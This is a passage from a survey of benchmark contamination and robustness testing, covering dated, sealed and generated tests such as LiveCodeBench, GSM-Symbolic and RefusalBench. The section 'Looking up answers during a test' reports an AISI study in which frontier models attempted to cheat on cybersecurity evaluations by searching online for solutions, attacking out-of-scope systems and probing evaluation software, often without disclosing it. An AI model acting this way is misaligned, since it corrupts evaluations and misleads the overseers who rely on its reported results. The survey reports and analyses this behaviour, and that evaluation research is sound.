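A model trained only on ImageNet with about the same accuracy on photos would be expected to score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so CLIP's effective robustness was about 36 points before the removal and 31 points after it. Near-copies and other very similar images explained only a small part of its advantage.

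The remaining data still contained many other drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed the whole domain of renditions. The researchers trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions, used it to select 57 million natural images from LAION, and trained CLIP on those alone. This model did much worse on renditions, and the paper concludes that CLIP's original success came from training on other renditions.

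The two results are compatible. For a test drawing of a dog, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the most similar drawings of dogs from the training data but left drawings of cats. CLIP could still learn what dogs look like from photos and what drawings look like from the drawings of cats. Without any drawings to train on, it could no longer combine the two. CLIP therefore performs well on new drawings but much less well on a style missing from its training data.

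The second experiment's training set was much smaller, so only a comparison with a mixed set of the same size can isolate the effect of the missing renditions. The classifier may also have left some renditions in the training set, in which case a perfectly clean set would have produced an even larger drop. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had decided against removing a whole domain because its boundary is unclear. They asked, for example, whether a tattoo counts as a sketch.

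These experiments show that a distribution-shift test can stop measuring how models handle unfamiliar inputs, even if its images stay the same. The sketches in ImageNet-Sketch are an unfamiliar style for a model trained on ImageNet but a familiar one for a model trained on web data. Newer models can therefore score higher because their training data is broader, not because they handle unfamiliar inputs better.

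ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark of blurred, compressed and otherwise distorted photos, also overlaps with web training data, because many web images already have these faults. LAION-C (2025) replaces them with artificial distortions designed not to resemble those in web data. This works only until developers add the new distortions to their training images, which anyone can do once the benchmark is published.

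### Looking up answers during a test

An agent with internet access can find an answer that was never in its training data, so even a test newer than the model can be compromised. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, gives evidence of this from cybersecurity tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. Every model tried to break the rules in some runs. One common method was searching the internet for solutions. Others included attacking systems outside the task and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

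AISI used another language model to read the full record of each run. This monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats the rates of attempted cheating as lower bounds. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the tests covered five models, and the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. That figure includes every type of attempted cheating, so the rate for look-ups alone is the same or lower.

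Models' attempts to cheat don't necessarily inflate published scores. AISI checks records by hand and knows of no successful cheating in its published results, though it can't rule out cases it missed. Asking the models about their cheating was unreliable, since they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

Looking up answers is a particular problem for comparisons over time, because an unchanged model with a search tool could score higher each year as people post more of a benchmark's solutions online. Testers can block internet access or check which pages the model opened, but blocking access also makes the test less like ordinary use.

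### Datasets designed to resist contamination

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing test questions in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. The proposal requires that the original text be impractical to recover, that a model give roughly the same answers as it would to the original, and that testers be able to convert the questions for use with other models.

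Their method relies on how a Transformer, the design behind most language models, processes text. The model computes intermediate results called keys and values for each token of a question and stores them in a cache, so it can write an answer without processing the question again. The procedure would be:

1. The benchmark's creators run each question through a widely used model, which serves as the reference.
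2. They publish the cache, one further internal state for the last token, and the answer in plain text. They keep the question itself private.
3. A tester converts the cache into the format of the model under test, which then generates an answer.

A company that collected these files by accident couldn't train on them in the usual way, which requires the question's tokens.

Al-Lawati and colleagues discuss several objections. Attackers have recovered text from such caches, although this is harder with the attention designs in many current models. Outsiders couldn't read the questions to look for faults. Converting caches between models is likely to introduce errors. A cache for 100,000 tokens takes 50 GB for Llama 2 7B, though they expect compression to reduce this to about 350 MB. The format also doesn't suit conversations or agent tasks, where each input depends on what the model did before.

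A more basic difficulty is that the requirements conflict. If the cache works as well as the original question, a user can probably get the model to write out the question by adding an instruction to repeat it. Adding enough noise to prevent this would probably also make the answers less reliable.

Developers could also train on the files deliberately. They could load the cached question, compare the model's output with the published answer and adjust the weights to reduce the error. They would not need the text of the question to do this. The proposal would therefore protect better against accidental contamination than against cheating.

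Robustness tests would be harder to run in this format because people outside the project couldn't reword or corrupt questions they can't read. The creators would have to prepare every variant in advance. A low score might also reflect a poor conversion rather than a weak model. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing scores on the plain and encoded versions of existing benchmarks. Testers would need to repeat that check for each new model. If a model is available only through a company's online service, the company would normally have to run the check, because outsiders can't load a cache into the model.

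## Tests newer than the model

Contamination is hard to detect afterwards, so many benchmarks try to prevent it by date. A dated test uses only material first published after the training cutoff of the models it tests, since a question that didn't exist at the cutoff can't be in the training data.

Dates also make a comparison possible. Testers can run a model on similar items from before and after its cutoff and see whether the score falls. A fall can have several sources:

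score before − score after = gain from leaked items + loss from changes in the world + difference in difficulty + chance

The difference between one model's scores on an older test and a newer one combines the gain from leaked items with the loss from changes in the world. Researchers who study contamination want to measure the gain, and those who study robustness over time want to measure the loss, but the two scores alone can't separate them.

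### LiveCodeBench

Programming contests are a convenient source of dated items because they produce new problems every week. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, built a benchmark from them as follows:

1. A program collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and records the date of each contest.
2. The researchers drop problems that contain images, accept several correct answers or have very high difficulty ratings.
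3. They collect tests that check whether a solution works, about 17 per problem. Where a site keeps its tests hidden, they use GPT-4 Turbo to write programs that generate test inputs.
4. They score each new model only on problems from after its cutoff, or after its release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff.

Old problems stay in the set with their dates, so testers retire them by moving the window forward.

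By May 2024, the benchmark had 511 problems, the oldest from May 2023. On the LeetCode problems, a DeepSeek model's score dropped sharply for those published since September 2023, the month the model was released. GPT-4o's score dropped for problems published since November 2023, its stated cutoff, and the score of Mistral's Codestral dropped for those published after January 2024.

Harder problems are an unlikely explanation, because a harder set of contests in September 2023 should have lowered GPT-4o's score that month too. The sites' own difficulty ratings also changed little. They labeled about 22% of the problems from before September 2023 "hard", compared with 25% of the later ones, though these counts cover all three sites. Changes in the world would also have had little effect, since contests require the same kinds of algorithms from month to month. Contamination is the most plausible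 cause.

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites related evidence from Codeforces programming problems. Models did much worse on problems published after their training cutoff, and on earlier problems their success rose with the number of times a problem appeared on GitHub. Problems that people copy often may also be easier, so this correlation doesn't prove memorization by itself.

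LiveCodeBench has grown since then, but the releases researchers use can be older than current models. *USA* (2026), a September 2026 paper on training language agents, used a release with 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, so the newest problems were 17 months old when the paper came out. A model with a training cutoff of August 2025, such as GPT-5.2, could have seen any problem in that release during training.

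### LiveBench and SWE-rebench

LiveBench applies the same idea to more subjects. White and colleagues started with 18 tasks in mathematics, coding, reasoning, data analysis, language and following instructions. In one task, a program adds typing errors to the abstracts of recent scientific papers and the model has to correct the errors. In another, the model has to put the shuffled sentences of a new film's plot summary back in order. A program scores every answer, without a person or language model as judge. Some questions are not based on recent material, including logic puzzles that a program generates and 50 handwritten questions about shapes.

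LiveBench's maintainers planned to replace about a sixth of its 1,000 questions each month, starting with the oldest and the easiest tasks. They keep new questions private for a month and rerun the leading 40 to 50 models. This was still the published schedule when *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) collected results for 58 models in May 2026. By then LiveBench had 21 datasets in seven categories.

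LiveBench doesn't give each model its own window, so a model may have trained on questions that had been public for months. Comparing a model's scores on the private sixth and the public rest would be a weak check for this, because with about 167 private questions and a score near 60%, a gap of up to eight points could be due to chance. The private questions also aren't a random sample. One early update replaced 132 questions, all in mathematics.

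Retiring the easiest tasks keeps LiveBench difficult but makes its scores hard to compare over time. The best score was 64.7% in late 2024, and Akhtar and colleagues later recorded a best score of about 79%. Because the maintainers had been replacing easy tasks, the best models probably improved by more than the difference between these scores, but the two scores alone aren't enough to tell how much more.

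*SWE-rebench* (2025) uses an automated pipeline to collect new software tasks from GitHub. It also controls for differences in the program that lets a model read files, run commands and submit a repair. Developers usually write their own, and a better one can raise a score without any change to the model. The SWE-rebench team runs every model itself with the same simple program, the same prompts and, where a model supports it, a 128,000-token context window. It doesn't use the models' built-in tool-calling functions, because only some models have them. This makes scores easier to compare, but they may understate what a model can do in a product designed around it.

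Recent tasks can still be faulty. OpenAI found unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified, even though experts had reviewed its tasks. SWE-rebench's tasks also come from real bug reports, and an automated pipeline adds them continuously, which leaves people less time to read them.

### Scoring models by compression

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) collects newly published text and measures how well language models can compress it, so it needs no questions and answers.

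Compression saves space by using short codes for likely text and longer codes for unlikely text. A method called arithmetic coding can use a language model's probabilities for this. It starts with the range of numbers from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens, so that a token with a probability of 20% gets a fifth of the range. It keeps the part belonging to the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the final range equals the probability of the whole text. Identifying a range of width p takes about −log₂ p bits, so the ideal length of the code is

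B = −Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A token with a probability of one half adds one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand adds about ten. A model that predicts the text better therefore always needs fewer bits. Tan and colleagues divide B by the text's original size:

compression rate = 100 × B / (8 × number of bytes)

If a model needs 480 bits to encode a text of 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits), its rate is 6%, and lower rates are better. Dividing by the text's size in bytes makes rates comparable between models that split text into different tokens. The calculation leaves out the space needed to store the model.

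The researchers tested 80 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, on 7,000 texts from July 2026. The texts came from 14 categories of news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. Gemma-4-31B had the best (lowest) average rate, 6.00%. Larger models generally did better. A curve fitted to the results falls from 8.5% at one billion parameters to 7.0% at ten billion, and model size accounts for about 92% of the variation.

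The results for single categories are more informative about robustness. Llama 2 13B, released in 2023, compressed the July 2026 news to 7.99%, better than the 8.35% of Qwen3-14B, which came out two years later. On C++ code, Qwen3-14B did much better, at 3.44% against 4.37%. So how well a model predicts new text depends on both the kinds of text it learned from and how recent that text was.

The amount of preceding text can also affect which model does better. RWKV7-G1J-7.2B, which processes text step by step with a fixed-size memory, was slightly better than Qwen3-8B near the start of scientific papers but 0.37 points worse between 16 and 32 kilobytes from the start.

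Models with better rates on technical text also scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (a rank correlation of −0.88, where −1 is a perfect match). But larger models do better on both, so the correlation might be much weaker among models of the same size. MMLU is also an old public test that may have leaked into training data, which makes it less suitable for checking a measure meant to resist contamination.

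A compression rate doesn't show whether a model can do much of what people use models for, such as following instructions or repairing programs, so Tan and colleagues limit the method to base models. The method also requires the probability of every token in a text, which companies often don't provide when they offer a model only through an online service. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have trained on a copy of a text from before its publication, and that each month's texts can leak into the training data of later models. They therefore have to keep collecting new text, but next year's news may be easier or harder to compress than this year's.

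### New claims that old knowledge can answer

Even a text that nobody had published before the cutoff may contain little new information. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, studied this problem in benchmarks for automated fact-checking, in which a system searches the web for evidence and decides whether a claim is true. They collected 901 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined between October and December 2025. They then estimated whether six models already knew the evidence:

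1. They asked each model to write a fact-checking article about a claim from memory.
2. GPT-4o mini extracted the pieces of evidence from that article and from the professionals' article.
3. A program paired the two sets of evidence, using each piece at most once, so as to get the highest total similarity. It divided the total by the number of pieces in the professionals' article.
4. They flagged the claim if the result passed a threshold on three different measures of similarity, one based on shared words and two on meaning.

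For example, suppose the professionals used four pieces of evidence, and the model's article matched three with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 but missed the fourth. The result is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0) / 4 = 0.6, which is the threshold on the measures of meaning.

Depending on the model, this procedure flagged 17% to 29% of the claims. One flagged claim, from December 2025, was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which happened in Scarborough in 2022. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. That claim was new, but a model could reject it from his birth year, 2006, and the constitutional minimum age of 30.

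The flagged share depends heavily on the threshold. The models averaged between 53% and 60% on the measures of meaning, so many claims were probably close to it. Two people with expertise in journalism or fact-checking judged 180 claims, and the two measures matched their judgments on 76% and 82% of them.

He and his colleagues then gave the models a web search tool and compared their accuracy on flagged claims with their accuracy on the others. The last column of the table shows how much the flagged claims add to a model's overall accuracy, which is the share of flagged claims multiplied by the gap in accuracy.

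| Model | Claims flagged | Accuracy on flagged claims | Accuracy on the rest | Added to overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.1% | 61.0% | 52.9% | 1.4 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.0% | 65.2% | 55.6% | 2.2 points |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 22.9% | 71.4% | 60.9% | 2.4 points |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 20.1% | 74.6% | 66.8% | 1.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 57.9% | 52.9% | 1.0 points |
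| Qwen3.5-122B | 29.3% | 74.6% | 63.7% | 3.2 points |

The study's headline inflation figure of up to 11.34 points is the gap in macro-F1 between flagged and other claims for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Macro-F1 gives the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence" equal weight, however often each occurs. The benchmark's overall score was too high by a different amount, at most about three points in accuracy.

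Part of the gap may not be due to memory, because claims about well-documented facts are easier both to remember and to look up. He and colleagues checked that the two groups had similar topics and styles, but that doesn't make the evidence equally easy to find. Two of the models explored fewer different lines of search on flagged claims, which could be because they remembered the answers or because the evidence was easier to find. A better test would compare two models on claims that only one of them could answer from memory.

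The rankings changed noticeably in macro-F1 but hardly at all in accuracy. In macro-F1, Gemini 3.0 Flash came first on flagged claims and fourth on the rest, while DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from last to second. But the top three on the remaining claims were only 0.3 points apart, and each model had its own set of flagged claims, so the models were compared on different claims.

To compare the models more fairly, He and colleagues kept only the 154 claims that no measure had flagged for any model. On these claims, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest macro-F1, at 55.9%, and an accuracy of 55.2%. Always answering "refuted" would have been right 68% of the time, more often than any of the six models. With so few claims, differences of several points between models can be due to chance.

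A claim that a model can check from memory is a poor test of whether it can find evidence about new events. Using old knowledge is legitimate, though, in a test of fact-checking in general.

### Measuring decay with dated data

Dated data can also show how fast a model gets worse as the world changes. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, studied this with five datasets covering periods of 7 to 84 years. They used relatively small models that they could train themselves, so they knew exactly which years each model had learned from. They proposed two protocols:

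- *Fixed split (Eval-Fix).* Choose a date, train a model on the data up to it and test it on each later period. Report the average score and the worst one.
- *Stream (Eval-Stream).* Train up to each period in turn, and test each time on the next K periods. With yearly periods and K = 3, the 2010 model faces data from 2011 to 2013 and the 2011 model faces data from 2012 to 2014.

If R(i, j) is the score in period j of a model trained up to period i, and there are T training periods, the average for the stream is

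(1 / TK) × Σᵢ Σⱼ R(i, j), with j running from i + 1 to i + K

The fixed split measures how a model decays without updates, while the stream measures how well a regularly updated model keeps up. The table gives fixed-split results for ordinary training, with results on held-out examples from the training years for comparison.

| Task | Score in the training period | Score in later periods | Drop |
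|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a student in a US yearbook photo | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Topic of a news article, from its headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Research field of a paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

Scores are percentages correct, except those for death in hospital, where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100. Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, but the drops in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores. They also tested 12 other training methods, including several designed to cope with distribution shift, and none was consistently better than ordinary training.

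Performance doesn't always decline steadily as the test data get newer. Models trained on yearbook photos from before 1970 did better on photos from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s, so time since training is only a rough guide to how much the data have changed.

Yao and colleagues also trained models on examples from both periods to check whether the later examples were simply harder. If they were, a model would do badly on them even after training on similar ones. The researchers concluded that shift caused the drops. But they had chosen datasets in which performance fell over time, so their results can't show how common decay is.

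Outsiders can't run that check on the largest language models because they can't retrain them for each period. A language model may score lower on news from after its cutoff because leaked answers raised its earlier scores, because it doesn't know about recent events, or for both reasons.

### Difficulty, cutoffs and clean windows

An older model can help separate leakage from difficulty if its cutoff comes before both sets of items. Suppose it scores 40% on the older items and 35% on the newer ones, while a model that may have trained on the older items scores 60% and 45%. The older model's five-point drop can't come from leaked items. The other model dropped ten points more, which is a rough estimate of its gain from leakage. The estimate is rough because the same increase in difficulty can lower two models' scores by different amounts, which methods for placing scores on a common scale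 try to correct. The older model may also have lost points because the world had changed more since its training.

Training cutoffs are often uncertain. He and colleagues list no cutoff for DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3.5, and Qwen's unusually high share of flagged claims might mean it had trained on material from late 2025. If the real cutoff is later than the stated one, some supposedly clean items may have been in the training data. That raises the score on the "after" items and makes contamination look smaller. Using the release date instead is safer but discards the items published between cutoff and release.

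Models also have different training cutoffs, so a fair comparison can use only items newer than every model in it. The 1,055-problem release of LiveCodeBench averages about 44 problems per month. A comparison that includes Gemini 3.0 Pro, whose cutoff is January 2025, can use only about 130 of them, and adding a newer model can leave none. If two models each solve about half of the 130, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about six percentage points, unless the tester can reduce it by comparing their answers problem by problem.

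### Sealed examinations and competitions

These problems with windows largely disappear if every model takes a new test at the same time. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose an examination modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad:

1. The organisers publish the rules, such as limits on time and length, but keep the questions and even the types of task secret.
2. They publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted questions, so that anyone can later check that nobody changed them.
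3. Developers submit a final version of each model before anyone reveals the questions.
4. The organisers run all the models with the same software and settings.
5. They then release the questions and the scoring software for others to check.

A developer can't tune a model to questions it hasn't seen, and it can't submit many versions and publish only the best result. Cruz and Aji cite evidence that developers tested up to 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, before making one public. The organisers could also add a simple robustness test by repeating some questions with small changes and reporting how consistently each model answers.

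Competitions already use parts of this design. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, describe several on Kaggle, the platform they work for. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do before laboratories had found out, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published results. The Konwinski Prize freezes models for three months and then tests them on software problems that people reported in the meantime. In both competitions, the answers don't exist when the teams submit, which protects the test much better than relying on an uncertain cutoff.

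Sculley and colleagues argue that testers should treat any question as leaked once it has gone online or to a company's server. By that standard, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench are exposed, because they use public material. But competitions can leak in other ways. In a Kaggle contest on detecting artificial signals in radio telescope data, the added signals had a different numerical precision from the background. The resulting tiny statistical differences were enough to tell the two apart, so participants could do well without learning to recognise the signals.

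Sealed examinations take a lot of work because somebody has to write good questions for each one, and Cruz and Aji would normally bar those writers from entering a model. A small set of tasks may favour some models by chance. Organisers can run an open model on their own computers, but they have to send questions to a closed one through its company's online service. They can't see whether the company uses other tools or models to answer, so Cruz and Aji would report closed models' results separately. Cruz and Aji have not yet tried the proposal.

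When a contest has to wait three months for answers, the models in it may also be out of date by the time the results arrive, given how fast scores rose on SWE-Bench Pro. Competition entries are often systems built for one task, so their results may be weak evidence of how well the general model inside them performs.

When every model answers the same questions, a test ranks them fairly even if the questions are unusually hard. But it can't show whether models have improved since the previous test unless the organisers also run some of the earlier open models on the new questions.

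## Tests generated by a program or another model

Dated tests have to wait for new material, and sealed examinations need people to write the questions. A generated test avoids both problems because a program or a model produces new items from a fixed specification. The specification defines what an item looks like, which parts may vary and how to work out the right answer. If the specification and the generator stay the same, items from different years differ only by chance, so the scores are comparable.

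What the test measures depends on which parts of the problem vary. An example problem is "Lena buys 5 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 10. How many does she have left?" The answer is 5 × 8 − 10 = 30.

| Change | New version | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | She buys 7 boxes of 9 and gives away 12 | 51 | The model had memorized the old answer, or can't apply the method reliably to other values |
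| An irrelevant clause | Three of the boxes are blue | 30 | The model uses a number just because it is there |
| An edit that alters the solution | She gives away 10% of the pencils | 36 | The model applies a familiar method without checking that it still fits |

New numbers test robustness to ordinary variation between problems of the same kind, and the irrelevant clause tests robustness to distraction. The percent sign tests whether a model notices a small change that matters, since a model that is too stable will still answer 30.

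*MATH-Perturb* (2025) includes "simple" edits, after which the original solution method still works, and "hard" edits, after which it fails. According to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), the edited problems come from level 5 of MATH, the hardest level of that competition set. A lower score on the hard edits is difficult to interpret because they also require more difficult mathematics. A tester would need to check how many of the wrong answers are the ones the original method gives, since those would suggest that the model was still using it.

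### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied the idea to the GSM8K arithmetic problems. They did the following:

1. They took 100 GSM8K questions and replaced the names and numbers with variables.
2. They gave each variable a range close to the original values, and added conditions such as divisibility so that the answers would be whole numbers.
3. They drew 50 versions of each question, which made 50 test sets of 100 questions.
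4. They ran 25 models on these sets, including GPT-4o and o1-preview.

The models' scores varied from set to set, with a gap between the best and worst sets of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 questions was on the high side of the scores on the new sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did, and adding clauses that required more steps lowered them further. Clauses that looked relevant but weren't had the biggest effect, cutting performance by up to 65%. Showing the models worked examples with similar distractions didn't solve the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

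The spread between sets is weak evidence for that conclusion. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 4.5 standard errors apart, or 18 points. The observed gaps of 12 to 15 points are therefore no larger than chance would produce.

The spread is still informative because the models always chose the most probable next token, so their answers involved no random sampling. If a model had solved each template either every time or never, it would have had the same score on all 50 sets. A gap of 12 points implies that the result depended on the names and numbers in roughly 28 or more of the 100 templates. But a student who sometimes makes multiplication mistakes would also produce a spread, and we wouldn't usually conclude that the student can't reason.

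The drop from the original questions is harder to dismiss. If each model were equally likely to do better or worse on the original questions, 21 or more of 25 would do better less than once in a thousand times. However, all the models took the same 100 original questions, and models tend to make similar mistakes, so most would do better together if the original numbers happened to be slightly easier. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the number ranges similar and checked that the models could handle the arithmetic, which makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B but larger for Gemma2-9B and several Phi models. As with GSM1k, this difference between model families suggests contamination more than harder questions.

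A drop of 65% is far too large to be chance, but it may partly reflect ambiguous wording. School problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so if the clause said that three of Lena's pencils were broken, some people would subtract them too. The best check would be to give people the same questions.

These results describe the models of 2024. A drop measured then can't establish that current models lack true mathematical understanding, although *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, from November 2025, still cites many studies as having shown this of language models. Grade-school templates are also unlikely to separate today's best models. When Islam and colleagues generated problems in 2026 for a group that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, they kept only the hard ones because the easy and medium ones showed so little difference between models. In the survey of 60 benchmarks, templated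 tests saturated no differently from the rest.

### Problems built from graphs

A template inherits its difficulty from the question it came from. DyVal, a 2024 benchmark by Zhu and colleagues that Chen and colleagues list among the dynamic tests of reasoning, lets the tester set the difficulty instead. It builds each problem from a directed acyclic graph, a network of steps in which no step depends on its own result. For arithmetic, the program works roughly like this:

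1. The tester sets the size of the graph, such as how many layers of operations it has.
2. The program puts random numbers at the starting points and random operations at the other points.
3. It calculates the value at every point. The value at the last point is the answer.
4. It describes the graph in words and asks for the last value.

A graph with two layers might add 3 and 4, subtract 2 from 5, and multiply the results: (3 + 4) × (5 − 2) = 21. If every operation takes two inputs and no result is used twice, a graph with two layers has 3 operations, one with three layers has 7, and one with five layers has 31.

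Scores can fall steeply as graphs grow even if a model is equally accurate at every step. A model that gets each operation right 99% of the time will solve 93% of the three-layer problems but only 73% of the five-layer ones. A fall of that size is therefore not evidence that the model stops reasoning at a certain depth.

To compare models over time, the tester can keep the graph size constant for years. Once the best models approach 100%, the tester can add larger graphs while still running the old size. Graph size only partly measures difficulty, though, because multiplying 387 by 46 counts as one operation, the same as adding 3 and 4.

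Islam and colleagues use graphs to make questions from textbooks. When a model wrote questions directly from a chapter, they were often only superficially connected to the material. So they have the model first build a chain of steps that uses concepts from the chapter, then write a question whose solution follows that chain. A second model checks each step, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch. A larger graph should make a harder question here too, but they did not explore this much.

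### Images perturbed against the tested model

In all these tests, the items don't depend on which model takes the test. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, a different team from the one behind GSM1k, generate separate images for each model. They need three components: the model under test, an image generator and a reference model that decides whether a changed image still shows the same thing. Their main reference is CLIP. For each test photo, the procedure is:

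1. The generator changes the photo slightly in a direction that makes the tested model more likely to misclassify it.
2. The reference classifies the result. If it still gives the original label, the changed image replaces the previous one.
3. These steps repeat up to 50 times. If the reference gives a different label, the procedure stops and keeps the last image that passed.

The score compares the tested model's accuracy on the perturbed images (PA) with its standard accuracy on the original ones (SA):

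FMR = PA / SA × 100%

ResNet50, a common image classifier, got 76.3% of ImageNet photos right but only 33.2% of the perturbed ones. Its score is the ratio of the two, 43.5%. The score measures how much of its accuracy a model keeps on perturbed images that the reference still recognises. The reference itself would score 100% on these images because they passed its own check.

The table compares this measure with ImageNet-C, the fixed set of distorted photos. All four models are versions of ResNet50.

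| Training | Original photos | ImageNet-C | Perturbed images | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 39.2% | 33.2% | 43.5% |
| With adversarial noise and restyled images | 76.3% | 52.6% | 33.2% | 43.5% |
| With mixtures of altered images (AugMix) | 76.7% | 48.3% | 40.9% | 53.4% |
| With discrete adversarial changes (DAT) | 76.6% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 71.4% |

Training with noise and restyled images added 13 points on ImageNet-C but none on the perturbed images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such methods fit the fixed benchmark too closely. The two tests may instead measure different things. The generator mainly changes colours, textures and sometimes shapes, so a model could have become better at handling noise without improving on the perturbed images.

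Dividing by standard accuracy can also exaggerate differences. On CIFAR-10, a model trained to resist small adversarial changes had an FMR of 66.2%, compared with 57.8% for an ordinary model. But its standard accuracy was ten points lower, so it classified about 57% of its perturbed images correctly, compared with 55% for the ordinary model.

Changing the generator made little difference. ResNet50's FMR stayed between 41.1% and 43.8% across five generators. The weakest models changed rank, but the three strongest in that comparison stayed in the same order.

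Changing the reference could matter much more, because the reference limits how far the generator can change an image. An experiment with nine classes of ImageNet photos gives some evidence of this. With large steps, CLIP rejected 52% of the changed images of primates, and a smaller ResNet scored 62.2% on that class. With small steps, CLIP accepted all of them, and the ResNet scored 27.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high score to CLIP's weakness on primates, which meant that only the easy images passed. On dogs, where CLIP had rejected few images even with large steps, the ResNet's score stayed at 18%. The step size changed as well, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reference.

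If a tester replaced CLIP, the reference model, with a better model in 2027, the new reference would recognise images that had been altered more heavily. The generator could then make larger alterations, and an unchanged classifier would probably score lower than in 2026. The tester could easily mistake the lower score for a loss of robustness. To avoid that, the tester would need to run several of the same classifiers with both references.

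Keeping the old reference forever causes a different problem. Once classifiers become better than the reference, they may recognise nearly everything it accepts, and the test saturates. They can even lose points for correct answers. For example, if the generator has turned a dog into something people would call a wolf, but the reference still accepts it as a dog, a classifier that answers "wolf" is marked wrong. A majority vote of several models, which Zhang and colleagues also use, makes such errors rarer, but the score still changes when the models in the group change.

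### RefusalBench and its theorem

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, use language models to generate the items. They test selective refusal, which is whether a model declines to answer when the documents supplied with a question are too flawed to support an answer. If a document gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, for example, the model should refuse and give contradiction as the reason. They produce the items as follows:

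1. They choose 100 questions that leading models answer correctly from intact documents.
2. They select one of 176 editing instructions. These cover six types of flaw at three levels of severity. At the lowest level, a competent model should still answer.
3. Four language models each carry out the edit separately.
4. All four then check every result, and an item enters the benchmark only if they all approve it.

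One version of the benchmark has 1,600 items with a single passage each, and Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy on it, at 73.0%. The other version has 1,506 items with ten passages each. DeepSeek-R1 did best on that one, at 47.4%, while Claude 4 Sonnet fell to 36.1%. The answerable items are needed because a model could otherwise do well by refusing everything. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made on the single-passage version, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

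Muhamed and colleagues argue that generated tests stay accurate while fixed ones don't. Let gₜ be a model's true average score on the cases that matter in round t. Let Δ be the largest difference between the original value, g₀, and the value in any later round. A fixed test has n items from round 0. A generated test has m new items in each of the rounds from 0 to T. Then

Pr(the fixed test is ever off by more than ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2n(ε − Δ)²), if Δ < ε

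Pr(the generated test is ever off by more than ε) ≤ 2(T + 1) · exp(−2mε²)

With 1,200 new items per round, for example, there is a 95% probability that the scores from all ten rounds will be within five points of the true value. The fixed test has no such guarantee if the true value has moved by five points or more. Muhamed and colleagues also prove that once the true value has moved by more than a given margin, a large fixed test will almost certainly be off by more than that margin in some round.

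The theorem's title refers to contamination, but its mathematics doesn't describe it. The definitions hold the model fixed and let the relevant cases change, so Δ measures how much those cases have changed, not how much the model has memorized. If the cases never change but a model has memorized the whole fixed test, Δ is zero and the first bound implies that the fixed score is accurate. Like the earlier bounds on reusing a test set, this bound doesn't apply to a model that has memorized the items. The theorem therefore doesn't show that fresh items protect against memorized answers, although they do.

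A bounded error also doesn't make scores comparable over time. If the relevant cases change, a score of 70% this year and 60% next year can both be accurate but measure different things. If the cases don't change, Δ is zero, and a fixed test that no model had been trained on would work just as well.

The second bound also assumes that the items are independent draws, but RefusalBench makes about 16 items from each of its 100 base questions, and a model that misreads a passage may fail several of them. If the correlation between items from the same question is 0.2, then 1,600 items contain as much information as 400 independent ones, and the margin of error doubles. More edits of the same questions would hardly reduce it, so the maintainers would need new base questions.

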